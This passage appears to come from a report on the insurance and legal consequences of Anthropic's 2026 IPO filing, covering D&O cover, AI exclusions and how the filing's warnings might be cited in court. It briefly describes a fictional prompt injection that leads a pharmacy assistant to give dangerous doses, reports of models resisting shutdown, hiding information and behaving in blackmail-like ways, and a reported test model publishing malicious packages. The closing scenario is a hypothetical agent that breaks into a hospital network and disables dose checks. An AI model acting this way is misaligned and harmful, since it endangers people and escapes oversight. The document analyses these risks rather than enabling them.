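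Directors can also be liable for breaching their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring a central risk, or ignore serious warnings about it. Delaware's Supreme Court let such a claim go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Shareholders made a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which D&O insurers paid.

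Shareholders might bring a comparable suit against Anthropic's board after a serious accident with one of the company's models. The company would struggle to argue that AI safety was a minor part of its business, since its charter makes responsible development its purpose. But oversight claims are among the hardest to win in corporate law, and a board that received regular safety reports and acted on them would have a good defence.

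Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation offers no special protection under Section 11, because a director who properly balanced profit and safety could still have signed a misleading S-1. That status may also give investors more statements to challenge. A broad promise to act responsibly is usually too vague to support a suit, but a specific claim about how the company tests its models could support one if it were false.

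### Control by the trust and the founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust will fill a majority of the seats on Anthropic's board. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders control a separate company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, because they can overrule the trust if employees support them.

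This arrangement could affect derivative suits, which shareholders bring on a company's behalf, in two ways. Before suing, a shareholder must usually ask the board to sue or show that at least half of the directors could not judge the request impartially. Directors chosen by disinterested trustees may look more impartial than directors chosen by the founders, which would make suits harder to start. But Delaware law can treat a party that elects most of the board or holds most of the votes as a controlling stockholder. Plaintiffs could argue that both the trust and the founders' company qualify, and courts look more closely at deals in which a controller has a conflict of interest, such as a merger that gave the founders special benefits.

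The trust's special shares and the Class F share carry no right to profits, so holding them gives nobody a financial reason to favour one deal over another. The founders' other shares could still create a conflict.

A standard D&O policy might not cover the trustees, who elect directors but need not be directors or officers themselves. If it didn't, they would need a clause adding them to Anthropic's policy, or a policy of their own. The directors they elect face the same Section 11 liability as every other director.

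### D&O prices

American D&O prices rose steeply from 2019 to 2021, as shareholder suits became more expensive and insurers cut the limits they offered. New insurers then entered the market and few companies went public, so prices fell from 2022. Prices were falling more slowly by 2025, but buyers still had plenty of insurers to choose from. The industry calls these conditions a soft market.

Price surveys mostly track renewals by listed companies and rarely separate out AI companies or new listings. A company can therefore pay more even as average prices fall. For example, a private company might pay $10,000 for each $1 million of cover and buy $50 million, for a premium of $500,000. If prices then fell 10 percent and the company listed and bought $500 million of cover at the new rate, it would pay $4.5 million, nine times as much. In practice, its rate would probably rise, because insurers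 charge more for the risk of an IPO suit.

Newer evidence suggests that insurers were examining AI companies more closely. In *IPO hopefuls face a tougher test of AI claims and D&O limits*, Snape (2026) reported that an executive at the insurance broker Relation advised brokers to help companies assess their cover well before an offering. AI-related securities class actions in the United States had already roughly doubled, from seven in 2023 to 15 in 2024, and many accused companies of exaggerating what their AI could do. Fifteen is still a small share of the more than 200 securities class actions that investors file in a typical year.

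Companies can try to reduce the risk by limiting where and how investors sue. According to The D&O Diary, insurers have generally welcomed clauses that send Section 11 suits to federal court, because the clauses prevent investors from also bringing the same case in state court. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld such clauses in 2020. SpaceX went further, with terms that might force investors into individual arbitration. Many lawyers read a 2025 change in Delaware law as ruling this out for companies incorporated there, so Anthropic probably could not adopt similar terms.

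According to the article, the stricter terms are unlikely to save insurers much, since investors may challenge the terms themselves. It predicts that insurers will still judge a company by its governance, board independence and disclosure controls, because a large fall in the share price will attract lawsuits anyway. Anthropic's trust may help it on board independence. But founder voting control, which Anthropic also has, can lead insurers to change their prices, retentions and terms, according to the article.

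## How insurers read the filing

The S-1 mattered to insurers beyond Anthropic's own policies because they also insure thousands of businesses that use Claude. If the model causes a loss, an insurer may have to pay for it under a policy that doesn't mention AI.

### Reactions from October to December 2026

The insurance trade press treated the filing as news for brokers. On the day Anthropic filed, *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity* (Lucas, 2026) reminded brokers that their clients were using Anthropic's products, and predicted that lawyers would cite the filing in court. A day later, *The AI tool Australian insurers deploy could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity"* (Lucas, 2026) pointed out that insurers use Claude too, and discussed the filing alongside warnings from two Australian regulators. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks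 and insurers, had warned boards in April, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) followed in May. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that ASIC cited a case in which a court penalised a financial firm that had failed for more than four years to protect clients from cyber threats. Australian boards and their insurers therefore had reason to worry about these risks months before the filing.

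On 28 October Sellers reported for Insurance Business Australia that the cyber chief of the insurer Liberty had called Anthropic's warning about catastrophe risk "a signal". The remark is not evidence that Liberty had changed its prices or policies. Sellers also noted that Anthropic's share sale included a public offer in Australia, which gives insurers there a more direct interest. Australian law lets investors claim compensation for a misleading prospectus, so an insurer that covers Anthropic's directors has to consider lawsuits there as well.

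Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market*, a 29 October analysis by Jennifer Mandato, described the filing as a message for insurers still working out how to deal with the technology.

By mid-November, trade writers were discussing policy wording. Lucas (2026) warned in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions (E&O) policies, which cover professional mistakes, and that most brokers' clients had not checked theirs. On the same day, Phillips (2026) called AI a "blind spot" for cyber insurers in *Viewpoint*. At the end of the month, Sellers (2026) suggested in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic's position on liability might matter more to insurers than its delay in training a new model or its call for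 mandatory checks.

Most of this was journalists' interpretation. Few insurance executives commented publicly on the warning itself, and no major reinsurer or rating agency appears to have responded by early December.

### One AI failure, four policies

Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that general liability, professional and cyber policies have covered silent AI losses because their wording did not exclude them. Regulation Tomorrow also includes D&O policies. Insurers and policyholders can therefore be unsure which policy applies.

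Suppose Northgate, the fictional software company, sells pharmacies an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. Someone hides instructions in a document that the assistant reads. The assistant then recommends dangerous doses and reveals other customers' prescriptions. Several people fall ill, the pharmacies lose business, and Northgate's share price drops. Patients, pharmacies and shareholders sue Northgate, which has four insurance policies that do not mention AI.

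| Policy | Why it might pay | Why the insurer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | An outsider manipulated the system and exposed personal data | Many cyber policies exclude bodily injury |
| Professional liability (E&O) | Northgate's product gave bad advice | The policy may exclude bodily injury |
| General liability | People fell ill | The policy may exclude professional services and lost or exposed data |
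| D&O | Shareholders say Northgate exaggerated its safety testing | The policy may exclude claims connected with bodily injury |

The illnesses are the hardest part to assign to a policy, because each insurer can argue that another policy covers them. If all the insurers succeed, Northgate must pay those patients itself.

Northgate may recover little even if every insurer accepts its share. For example, the claims might total $20 million, with $6 million for the illnesses, $5 million for the exposed records, $4 million for the pharmacies and $5 million for the shareholders. If each claim falls under a separate policy with a $5 million retention, the insurers would pay $1 million in total and Northgate would pay $19 million. A single policy covering all the claims, with the same retention, would pay $15 million.

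Freddie Scarratt of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re described the same confusion in The Royal Gazette's *AI liability a new frontier for insurers*, saying it was sometimes unclear whether a lawsuit over bad AI advice belonged under a cyber policy or a liability policy. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers were still silent on AI.

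Some cyber policies pay only for deliberate acts. Libatique (2026), in *When an AI does the hacking, does your client's cyber policy respond?*, warned that this wording leaves a gap when an AI system acts on its own. For example, when the four Anthropic models entered outside systems during tests, the organisations suffered real intrusions, but no person had decided to break in. Other policies depend less on intent. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, expects most cyber policies to treat AI-enabled attacks like any other attack, because they generally pay when a cyber incident occurs. This is less certain to help the victim of a model that nobody told to attack than the victim of a criminal who uses AI, whom it clearly helps.

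Insurers dislike silent AI because they have collected no premium for the risk and may not know how much of it they hold. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system on a production line. A human inspector might miss one faulty item, but the system could approve a whole defective batch and lead to thousands of identical claims.

Insurers had this problem before with "silent cyber", meaning cyber losses under policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded them. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers argued that a war exclusion applied, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck before the parties settled. Insurers responded by excluding cyber losses from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber cover. This let them charge for the risk, but they did little to reduce it. CSIS estimates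 that the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature, and says it never developed good ways to verify customers' security.

### The standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. In January 2026 it introduced three endorsements, amendments an insurer can attach to a policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the coverage each one removes.

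| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes libel, some invasions of privacy and some copying in advertisements. An insurer that chooses CG 40 48 can therefore stop covering AI-written advertisements while still paying if AI contributes to a physical accident.

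Verisk's definition of generative AI is wide, covering any machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Verisk said it based the definition on wording from government sources and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of American state insurance regulators.

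MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* gives the example of a five-person marketing firm that uses an AI tool to write an advertisement. A competitor sues because the text copies its trademarked slogan. The firm's owner expects the general liability insurer to pay for lawyers, but the insurer refuses because it added one of the exclusions to the policy at the last renewal.

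The case is harder if the owner rewrote half of the advertisement, including the slogan. The forms exclude injury "arising out of" generative AI. American courts often read that phrase as requiring only a loose causal connection, but they also tend to interpret exclusions narrowly when the wording is ambiguous. The insurer could argue that the advertisement came from an AI draft, while the owner could argue that a person chose the words that caused the lawsuit.

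Lyons's vision system may fall outside the exclusion. A system that only separates good parts from bad ones creates no text or images, although an insurer could argue that each decision is a "response". If that argument fails, an insurer that adopts the standard form would still be exposed to the many identical claims in Lyons's example.

It is also unclear how many insurers use the forms. Joe Lam, the Verisk executive who helped write them, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who works on insurance disputes, expected insurers to quickly add some kind of AI exclusion to most types of cover. But she also said that a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell, because nearly every business now uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk.

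The approval rate that CSIS cites, more than 80 percent of insurers' requests by April, is weak evidence of how many customers have lost cover, because approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. The Australian trade publication Insurance News, which carried comments by Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co, said the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers used the forms.

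### Broader exclusions

AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked state regulators to approve their own AI exclusions. AIG said in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to use its version. Berkley went furthest, with an "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies (fiduciary cover is for people who manage employee benefit plans). According to Insurance Journal, it excludes claims over the use or development of AI, a company's AI policies, and its failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

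An AI developer that accepted such an exclusion would lose most of the value of its D&O policy, because almost any shareholder suit over its prospectus would concern AI. A restaurant chain that uses a chatbot to schedule staff might lose little by accepting it. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic's insurers asked for this wording. A developer that wanted D&O cover would have to reject it, negotiate an exception or find another insurer.

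Brokers had objected to broad AI exclusions before Anthropic filed. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said on 15 October that such exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is often a new form of an existing risk and that insurers will find it impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Northgate's case supports Studer's argument, because the hidden instructions, the assistant's answer and the pharmacies' failure to check that answer all contributed to the illnesses, and an AI exclusion would lead to a dispute over each.

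Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that they keep insurers in the market. An underwriter who cannot exclude a risk that nobody knows how to price may refuse to cover the customer at all. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Marsh earns money by finding cover for clients and Verisk sells the forms. Lam's argument is strongest for losses that could hit many policyholders at once, and weakest for a single mistake that an insurer would have covered if an employee had made it.

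### Policies written for AI losses

Insurers can also end a policy's silence on AI by covering it explicitly, though the law firm Fenwick finds that they do this less often than they exclude it. In *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, Lerner (2026) reported in April that explicit AI cover was starting to emerge, though a few products are older. Munich Re has insured guarantees about the performance of AI systems since 2018. According to S&P Global, Axa XL introduced cyber cover in 2024 for businesses that develop their own generative AI models.

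Some newer policies pay only when an AI tool performs worse than it did in testing. The Canadian company Armilla began offering this type of cover in 2025, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. If a tool gives correct answers 95 percent of the time in the insurer's tests and its accuracy later drops to 80 percent, the policy may pay for the resulting claims. If its accuracy stays at 95 percent, a customer harmed by one of its errors may still have a good claim against the business, but the policy may not cover the business for it.

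The limits are also small for an AI developer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, has advertised up to $50 million of cover for losses from AI agents, one-thirtieth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. That could be ample for a company using an agent to answer customers' emails, but it would cover little of what a developer could lose when its model runs thousands of such agents.

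Swift (2026) reported in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class* that existing policies were expected to absorb a few large AI losses before separate AI cover became established. If so, the wording of those policies will determine who pays for the first large AI losses.

### What an underwriter can learn from the warning

Underwriters could reasonably dismiss the warning as legal caution, since Anthropic's lawyers had reason to include it whatever the company's managers believed. Its language is unusual, and an expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said AI was "not an ordinary technology risk". But an alarming description of a loss doesn't help an underwriter estimate how likely the loss is.

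One reason to take the warning seriously is that Anthropic knows more about its models than any insurer does. Underwriters rely on applicants to disclose what they know, so a developer's doubts about whether its own risk is insurable could be useful information. The warning is less useful if a company with fewer doubts would have written the same thing.

A small calculation makes this clearer. Suppose an underwriter starts with a 10 percent belief that Anthropic's managers consider an industry-breaking loss a realistic prospect. If they do, the chance that the warning appears in the S-1 is 95 percent. If they don't, cautious lawyers still include it 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the underwriter's belief after reading it is

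(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.12

The warning raises the belief that the company is worried only from 10 to 12 percent. If unworried companies included such a warning just 20 percent of the time, the belief would rise to about 35 percent. The clause about the whole insurance industry is rare enough to be somewhat informative now, but it will become less so if other AI developers copy it into their prospectuses.

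Anthropic had also been warning about its technology for years, so attentive underwriters learned little new from the filing. In spring 2026, a source in Insurance Times discussed the company's warnings about Claude Mythos, a model it had considered too dangerous for general release. The source thought the advance in capability was real and that Anthropic had presented it in a way that strengthened its reputation for responsibility. The source considered the reaction of banks and regulators better evidence than Anthropic's own words. An S-1 deserves somewhat more trust than a company's publicity, but an underwriter can still learn more from the past events disclosed in an S-1 than from the warnings in it.

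Most AI claims so far have little to do with catastrophes. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, the insurer Chubb's guide for corporate customers, calls AI "a multiplier of existing insured perils" and expects many incidents to look like familiar claims for fraud, privacy breaches or negligent advice. Doyle spoke of "very limited claim activity to date". But AI-related lawsuits rose 978 percent from 2021 to 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. Patent, copyright and personal injury claims made up about a third of them, with privacy violations counted as personal injury.

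An insurer can price this kind of claim without deciding whether AI might cause a $500 billion disaster. For a single pharmacy or marketing firm, Anthropic's warning has almost no effect on the premium. It matters more to an insurer with thousands of such customers, because of accumulation risk. The insurer could therefore leave individual premiums unchanged and still limit how many of its customers depend on the same developer.

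### Everest's scepticism about Mythos

In June 2026, more than four months before Anthropic published the S-1, Jim Williamson, the chief executive of the insurer and reinsurer Everest, gave one of the clearest arguments against alarm. Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026) reports that he was answering a question about cyber risk at a conference held by the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings.

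Williamson thought the media had exaggerated the danger from Mythos. He said the frightening case studies assumed a company with no defences. He also argued that AI helps defenders, and that criminals could use other people's models but not build anything like Mythos themselves. In his view, insurers were in "the same arms race we were before AI". He thought AI was extremely unlikely to let hackers bring down Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. He put such an event "way, way, way out of the tail", meaning beyond even the rare, extreme losses insurers usually plan for.

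Williamson's point about defences is a good reason not to estimate claims directly from a laboratory result. His point about criminals is weaker, because they don't need to build a powerful model if they can steal or rent one. An executive in Insurance Business' *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?* agreed that the cost of running such models limited attackers, but said this could change. Williamson was also talking about hackers, not AI agents that break into companies without instruction.

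Williamson and Anthropic could both be right, because a loss can be extremely unlikely and still exceed what insurers could pay, and Anthropic gave no probability. They differ more in emphasis, and each has a stake in how the risk is described. Everest sells cyber cover and hopes to insure data centre construction, while Anthropic could face lawsuits if it played down a risk.

### Prices, limits and wordings after the filing

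No public evidence shows that insurers raised prices, reduced limits or rewrote policies because of the filing. The trends the trade press described in November had begun before the filing.

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Berkley introduces its absolute AI exclusion |
| January 2026 | ISO's generative AI exclusions become available |
| April 2026 | Chubb's chief executive says Mythos has put policy conditions and pricing "on our minds" |
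| May 2026 | Cyber insurers are adjusting their catastrophe models for AI |
| July 2026 | McMullin reports more insurers asking regulators to approve ISO's exclusions |
| 15 October 2026 | Marsh's chief executive criticises broad exclusions |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic publishes its S-1 |
| 13 November 2026 | Lucas describes AI exclusions as spreading |

Evan Greenberg of Chubb made the April comment, reported in Loney (2026), *Chubb’s Greenberg*, in response to a product rather than a prospectus. Lyons, in Insurance Journal's 7 December issue, also traces the first move towards explicit wording to ISO's forms in January.

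Six weeks is too short for the filing's effect to appear. Most business policies last a year, so a customer that renewed in September will not see new terms until the following September. Many reinsurance contracts renew on 1 January, and the price an insurer pays for reinsurance affects what it charges its customers. American insurers must also file many new policy forms with state regulators before using them.

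Those filings offer one way to look for an effect later, because much of the material is public. If insurers were requesting about ten new AI exclusions a month before 26 October and continued at that rate, the S-1 probably made little difference. A jump to 30 a month could point to an effect, but the intrusions by AI agents and the FTC investigation became public around the same time and could also explain it.

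Prices would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic's November listing probably made its D&O insurance more expensive anyway. It would be better to compare the renewal terms of AI developers that did not list with those of other technology companies of similar size, but neither group normally publishes its terms.

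## Whether the risk language will be cited in litigation

A company that warns investors about a danger also creates a record that it knew about the danger. Injured people, shareholders and insurers could each quote that record for different purposes, and one group of plaintiffs has already done so.

### The prediction and the first complaint

Lucas made the prediction in Insurance Business on 26 October, the day Anthropic filed. The article's summary quotes the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says "it will be cited in litigation", without specifying the kind of lawsuit. Sellers published an article there a day later, and its summary lists Anthropic's exposures but doesn't include this prediction.

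A lawsuit cited the risk language 17 days after the October filing. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco, asking the court to halt development of the most advanced AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic on "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". It cites page 53 of the second amendment to the S-1, so the insurance warning was still in the filing on 10 November, eight days before the S-1 took effect.

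Lucas was right that plaintiffs would use the filing, although the complaint's introduction quotes the insurance warning instead of the phrase about existential risks. The plaintiffs also slightly strengthened the warning about the whole industry by dropping Anthropic's "potentially", though they kept its "may".

Plaintiffs can quote almost anything in a complaint, because it only sets out what they hope to prove. A quotation would matter more if a judge admitted the IPO filing as evidence or relied on it in a ruling, but neither appears to have happened by early December. No defendant had responded by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

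The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny reports that they object to five practices, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, they claim that the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks. Anthropic's warning is useful to them mainly as evidence that the company knew of those risks.

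The risk language does not help the nonprofits meet a more basic requirement. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a practice. But a warning about a future catastrophe cannot show that the nonprofits have lost anything. Lawyers had doubts about such suits even before this one, as the Law360 headline "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast" indicates.

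### A company's own words as evidence

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that someone offers to prove that its content is true. They do so mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. A company does not need to cross-examine itself, so Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) lets its opponents use its own statements against it. The rule covers statements that a company authorised, and statements that employees made about their work while employed. Anthropic's S-1 clearly qualifies. California has similar rules for its state courts, where the nonprofits sued.

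The rule only allows the S-1 to be used against Anthropic. The company could not normally use its own filing to prove that it takes safety seriously, because that would be hearsay. But if an opponent quotes part of a passage, Rule 106 lets Anthropic introduce the rest where fairness requires it. If a lawyer told a federal jury that the insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm, Anthropic could probably have the word "potentially" read to the jury as well.

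The sentence about existential risks is more complicated because in it Anthropic reports other people's concerns. If a plaintiff offered the sentence to prove that AI threatens humanity, Anthropic could object that those concerns are still hearsay. The objection would fail if the plaintiff offered it only to prove that Anthropic had heard the concerns, since it would not matter whether they were correct. Proving that Anthropic had heard them is often enough in an injury suit.

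### What a warning can prove in an injury suit

To win a negligence suit, an injured person must generally prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. Foreseeability matters to all three elements, because the law does not require people to guard against dangers they could not have anticipated.

Anthropic's risk factors would make it hard for the company to call certain harms unforeseeable. If a criminal used Claude to attack a water company, Anthropic might argue that the criminal's decision broke the causal chain between its model and the damage. That argument is weaker if the criminal's act was foreseeable, and Anthropic listed "infrastructure attacks" among the possible misuses of its models.

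Other passages could support an argument that Anthropic knew its precautions might fail. Ortutay reports that the company said its models could develop too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Straits Times article on the September version of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear and stressed the need to keep releasing models to stay competitive. A plaintiff's lawyer could combine these passages to argue to a jury that Anthropic saw the danger and carried on for commercial reasons.

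That argument could increase damages as well as help prove liability. California allows punitive damages if a defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been involved. Plaintiffs often struggle to show what senior managers knew, but an S-1 makes this easier because the chief executive has to sign it.

But knowing about a general danger is different from failing to take reasonable care. A car maker knows that people will die in its cars, but a jury cannot conclude from this alone that the brakes on one model were defective. An injured person would still need evidence about the particular model, the safeguards Anthropic used, the alternatives it rejected and the cause of the injury. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists of risks are normal in IPO filings. A danger included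 in a long list is weaker evidence of what managers expected than one included in a short list.

Rule 411 also limits how the insurance warning could be used in court. It bars evidence that someone did or did not have liability insurance if the purpose is to prove negligence or other wrongdoing. The rule exists because insurance is weak evidence of how carefully someone behaved, and knowing about it could influence how much a jury awards. An injured person therefore could not argue that Anthropic was careless to release a model without enough insurance.

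The rule does allow such evidence for other purposes. The nonprofits use the warning to show how much harm Anthropic thinks possible, and an injured person could try to do the same in federal court. Anthropic would reply that the warning is more prejudicial than informative, which is a separate ground for excluding evidence under Rule 403. A judge might compromise by admitting the words about the scale of harm and excluding those about insurers.

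Plaintiffs have quoted a technology company's S-1 in injury litigation before. Complaints in the federal cases over social media's effects on young people quote Snap's 2017 S-1, which called Snapchat its "flagship product". The word "product" helps plaintiffs because product-liability law does not generally apply to services, and the social media companies argued that their platforms were not products. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let some of the product claims continue after examining individual features of the platforms, so Snap's wording did not settle the question.

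The Snap example suggests that plaintiffs may find plain descriptions of Anthropic's business as useful as its warnings. The same question is still open for AI agents, so lawyers have reason to study which word Anthropic uses for Claude.

### How the same warning helps against shareholders

In a shareholder suit, the company is usually the side that wants to quote its risk factors. The "bespeaks caution" defence works only if the warnings were specific enough that a reasonable investor would not have been misled.

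A leading case concerns Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In 1988 investors bought $675 million of bonds to finance it. The prospectus stated that the owners believed the casino would earn enough to repay the bonds. It did not, and the bondholders sued. In *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit because the prospectus had also warned that the casino had no operating history, faced strong competition and might not earn enough to cover its debt. The court added that a vague or blanket warning would not have been enough.

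Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, specific warnings can protect a company from claims over its predictions, and Anthropic's warnings about autonomous models and insurance are fairly specific. If a model caused a disaster and the shares fell, investors who said they had been promised safe growth would have to explain why they relied on that promise despite 93 pages of risk disclosures. The doctrine covers only statements about the future, however. If a company falsely says its safeguards stopped every attack last year, a warning that safeguards might fail does not correct that statement.

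The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which protects forecasts outside IPOs, goes further than the judges' doctrine. Even without meaningful warnings, a company wins if investors cannot prove that it actually knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded IPOs, penny-stock offerings and several other kinds of deal that it thought especially open to abuse. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has no public record of earlier forecasts that investors can check.

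Anthropic therefore cannot use the defence based on actual knowledge for its S-1. This matters most under Section 11, where investors need not prove intent to deceive. The statute can, however, protect most forecasts in Anthropic's later quarterly and annual reports.

### Risks that have already happened

A warning can mislead if it describes a problem as possible when the problem has already occurred. In March 2018 Google staff discovered that a fault in Google+, the company's social network, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the fault would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors, which described such problems as possibilities, had not materially changed.

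Investors sued after the Wall Street Journal revealed the fault. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that a warning can mislead investors if it presents a risk as purely hypothetical when that risk has already materialised. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court applied this reasoning to Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on millions of users. Facebook argued that investors understand a risk factor as a statement about the future, and that the misuse had not yet hurt its business when it issued the warning. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands,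 though some other appeals courts have ruled more favorably for companies. Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco, so investors could probably sue it within the Ninth Circuit.

Anthropic's lawyers appear to have written the risk language with these cases in mind. Anthropic discloses that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented," whereas Alphabet failed to disclose that a risk it warned about had already materialized. *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors that models had already resisted shutdown, hidden information and behaved in ways resembling blackmail.

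The company had also published details of the intrusions that occurred during its cybersecurity tests. *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026) describes one from Anthropic's assessment of 9 September. A model called Claude Mythos 5 opened a disposable email account and published three versions of a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies examining suspicious software.

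Shareholders could hardly claim that Anthropic hid these events. To use the *Alphabet* ruling, they would need an important incident that Anthropic knew about by 18 November and described only as a possibility. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites press reports of other incidents, including an Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police and its access to paywalled Georgia vote data. Because those reports appeared before Anthropic filed publicly, it is harder to argue that omitting either incident would have misled the market. An incident that became public only after the listing would create more legal risk for the company.

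### Whether an insurer could call a loss expected

Insurance is for losses that may or may not happen, so an insurer can refuse to pay for a loss that the policyholder already knew about when it bought the policy. An insurer might quote the S-1 to argue that Anthropic knew a serious incident was coming.

California law makes that argument difficult. In *Montrose Chemical v. Admiral Insurance* (1995), an insurer refused to defend Montrose, which made the pesticide DDT, over pollution at a waste site. Before the policy began, the federal government had notified Montrose in writing that it might be liable. The California Supreme Court held that the risk was still insurable as long as it was uncertain whether Montrose would have to pay. If a government letter about a particular site did not make the loss "known", a warning to investors about unspecified future incidents should not either.

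Insurers responded by changing the standard general liability policy. It now excludes injury or damage if the policyholder knew before the policy began that some of it had already occurred. This wording is stricter than the *Montrose* rule, but an insurer still has to show that the policyholder knew about actual harm.

The standard policy also excludes injury that the policyholder "expected or intended". Some courts apply this exclusion only if the policyholder was practically certain harm would occur, while others require only a substantial probability. In *City of Carter Lake v. Aetna* (1979), a pump failed in an Iowa town and sewage flooded a house. The town did not fix the underlying problem, and the house flooded again several times. A federal appeals court made the insurer pay for the first flood but not for the later ones, which the town had good reason to expect.

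Under either test, "expected" has to mean more than "foreseeable". People are negligent when they fail to guard against foreseeable harm, so an exclusion for all foreseeable harm would remove most of what liability insurance covers. A broad public warning shows at most that Anthropic could foresee a catastrophe. If the same model repeatedly broke into hospital computer systems and Anthropic left it running, the case would be closer to the later floods in Carter Lake.

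An insurer might have more success citing what Anthropic said when it applied for cover. Applications for professional, cyber and D&O insurance often ask whether the applicant knows of any incident that could lead to a claim, and many policies exclude claims from incidents the applicant knew about. If an organisation whose systems Anthropic's models entered during testing later sued, an insurer could point to the company's September assessment. The risk factors would add little, because they do not identify a likely claimant.

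Publicity about the warnings also protects Anthropic here, because California's Insurance Code does not require an applicant to tell an insurer what the insurer already knows or should know. An underwriter that sold Anthropic a policy in December 2026 could hardly claim not to know about the warnings.

### One incident in three lawsuits

Suppose a fictional AI developer, Larkfield, has gone public with an S-1 that contains the same warnings as Anthropic's. Northgate, the fictional software company, uses one of Larkfield's agents to clean up its customer records. The agent finds a stored password, enters a hospital's network and switches off the software that checks drug doses, although nobody told it to. Five patients fall seriously ill and claim $60 million from Larkfield. Larkfield's share price drops, its shareholders sue, and its liability insurer refuses to pay.

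The table shows how each side might use the S-1. The first three rows concern the same sentence, in which Larkfield warned that its systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

| Lawsuit | Words quoted | Who quotes them, and why | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients against Larkfield | "take harmful actions independently" | The patients, to show that Larkfield could foresee the harm | A general warning does not show what Larkfield did wrong |
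| Shareholders against Larkfield | "take harmful actions independently" | Larkfield, to show that it warned investors | The warning does not excuse hiding an earlier incident |
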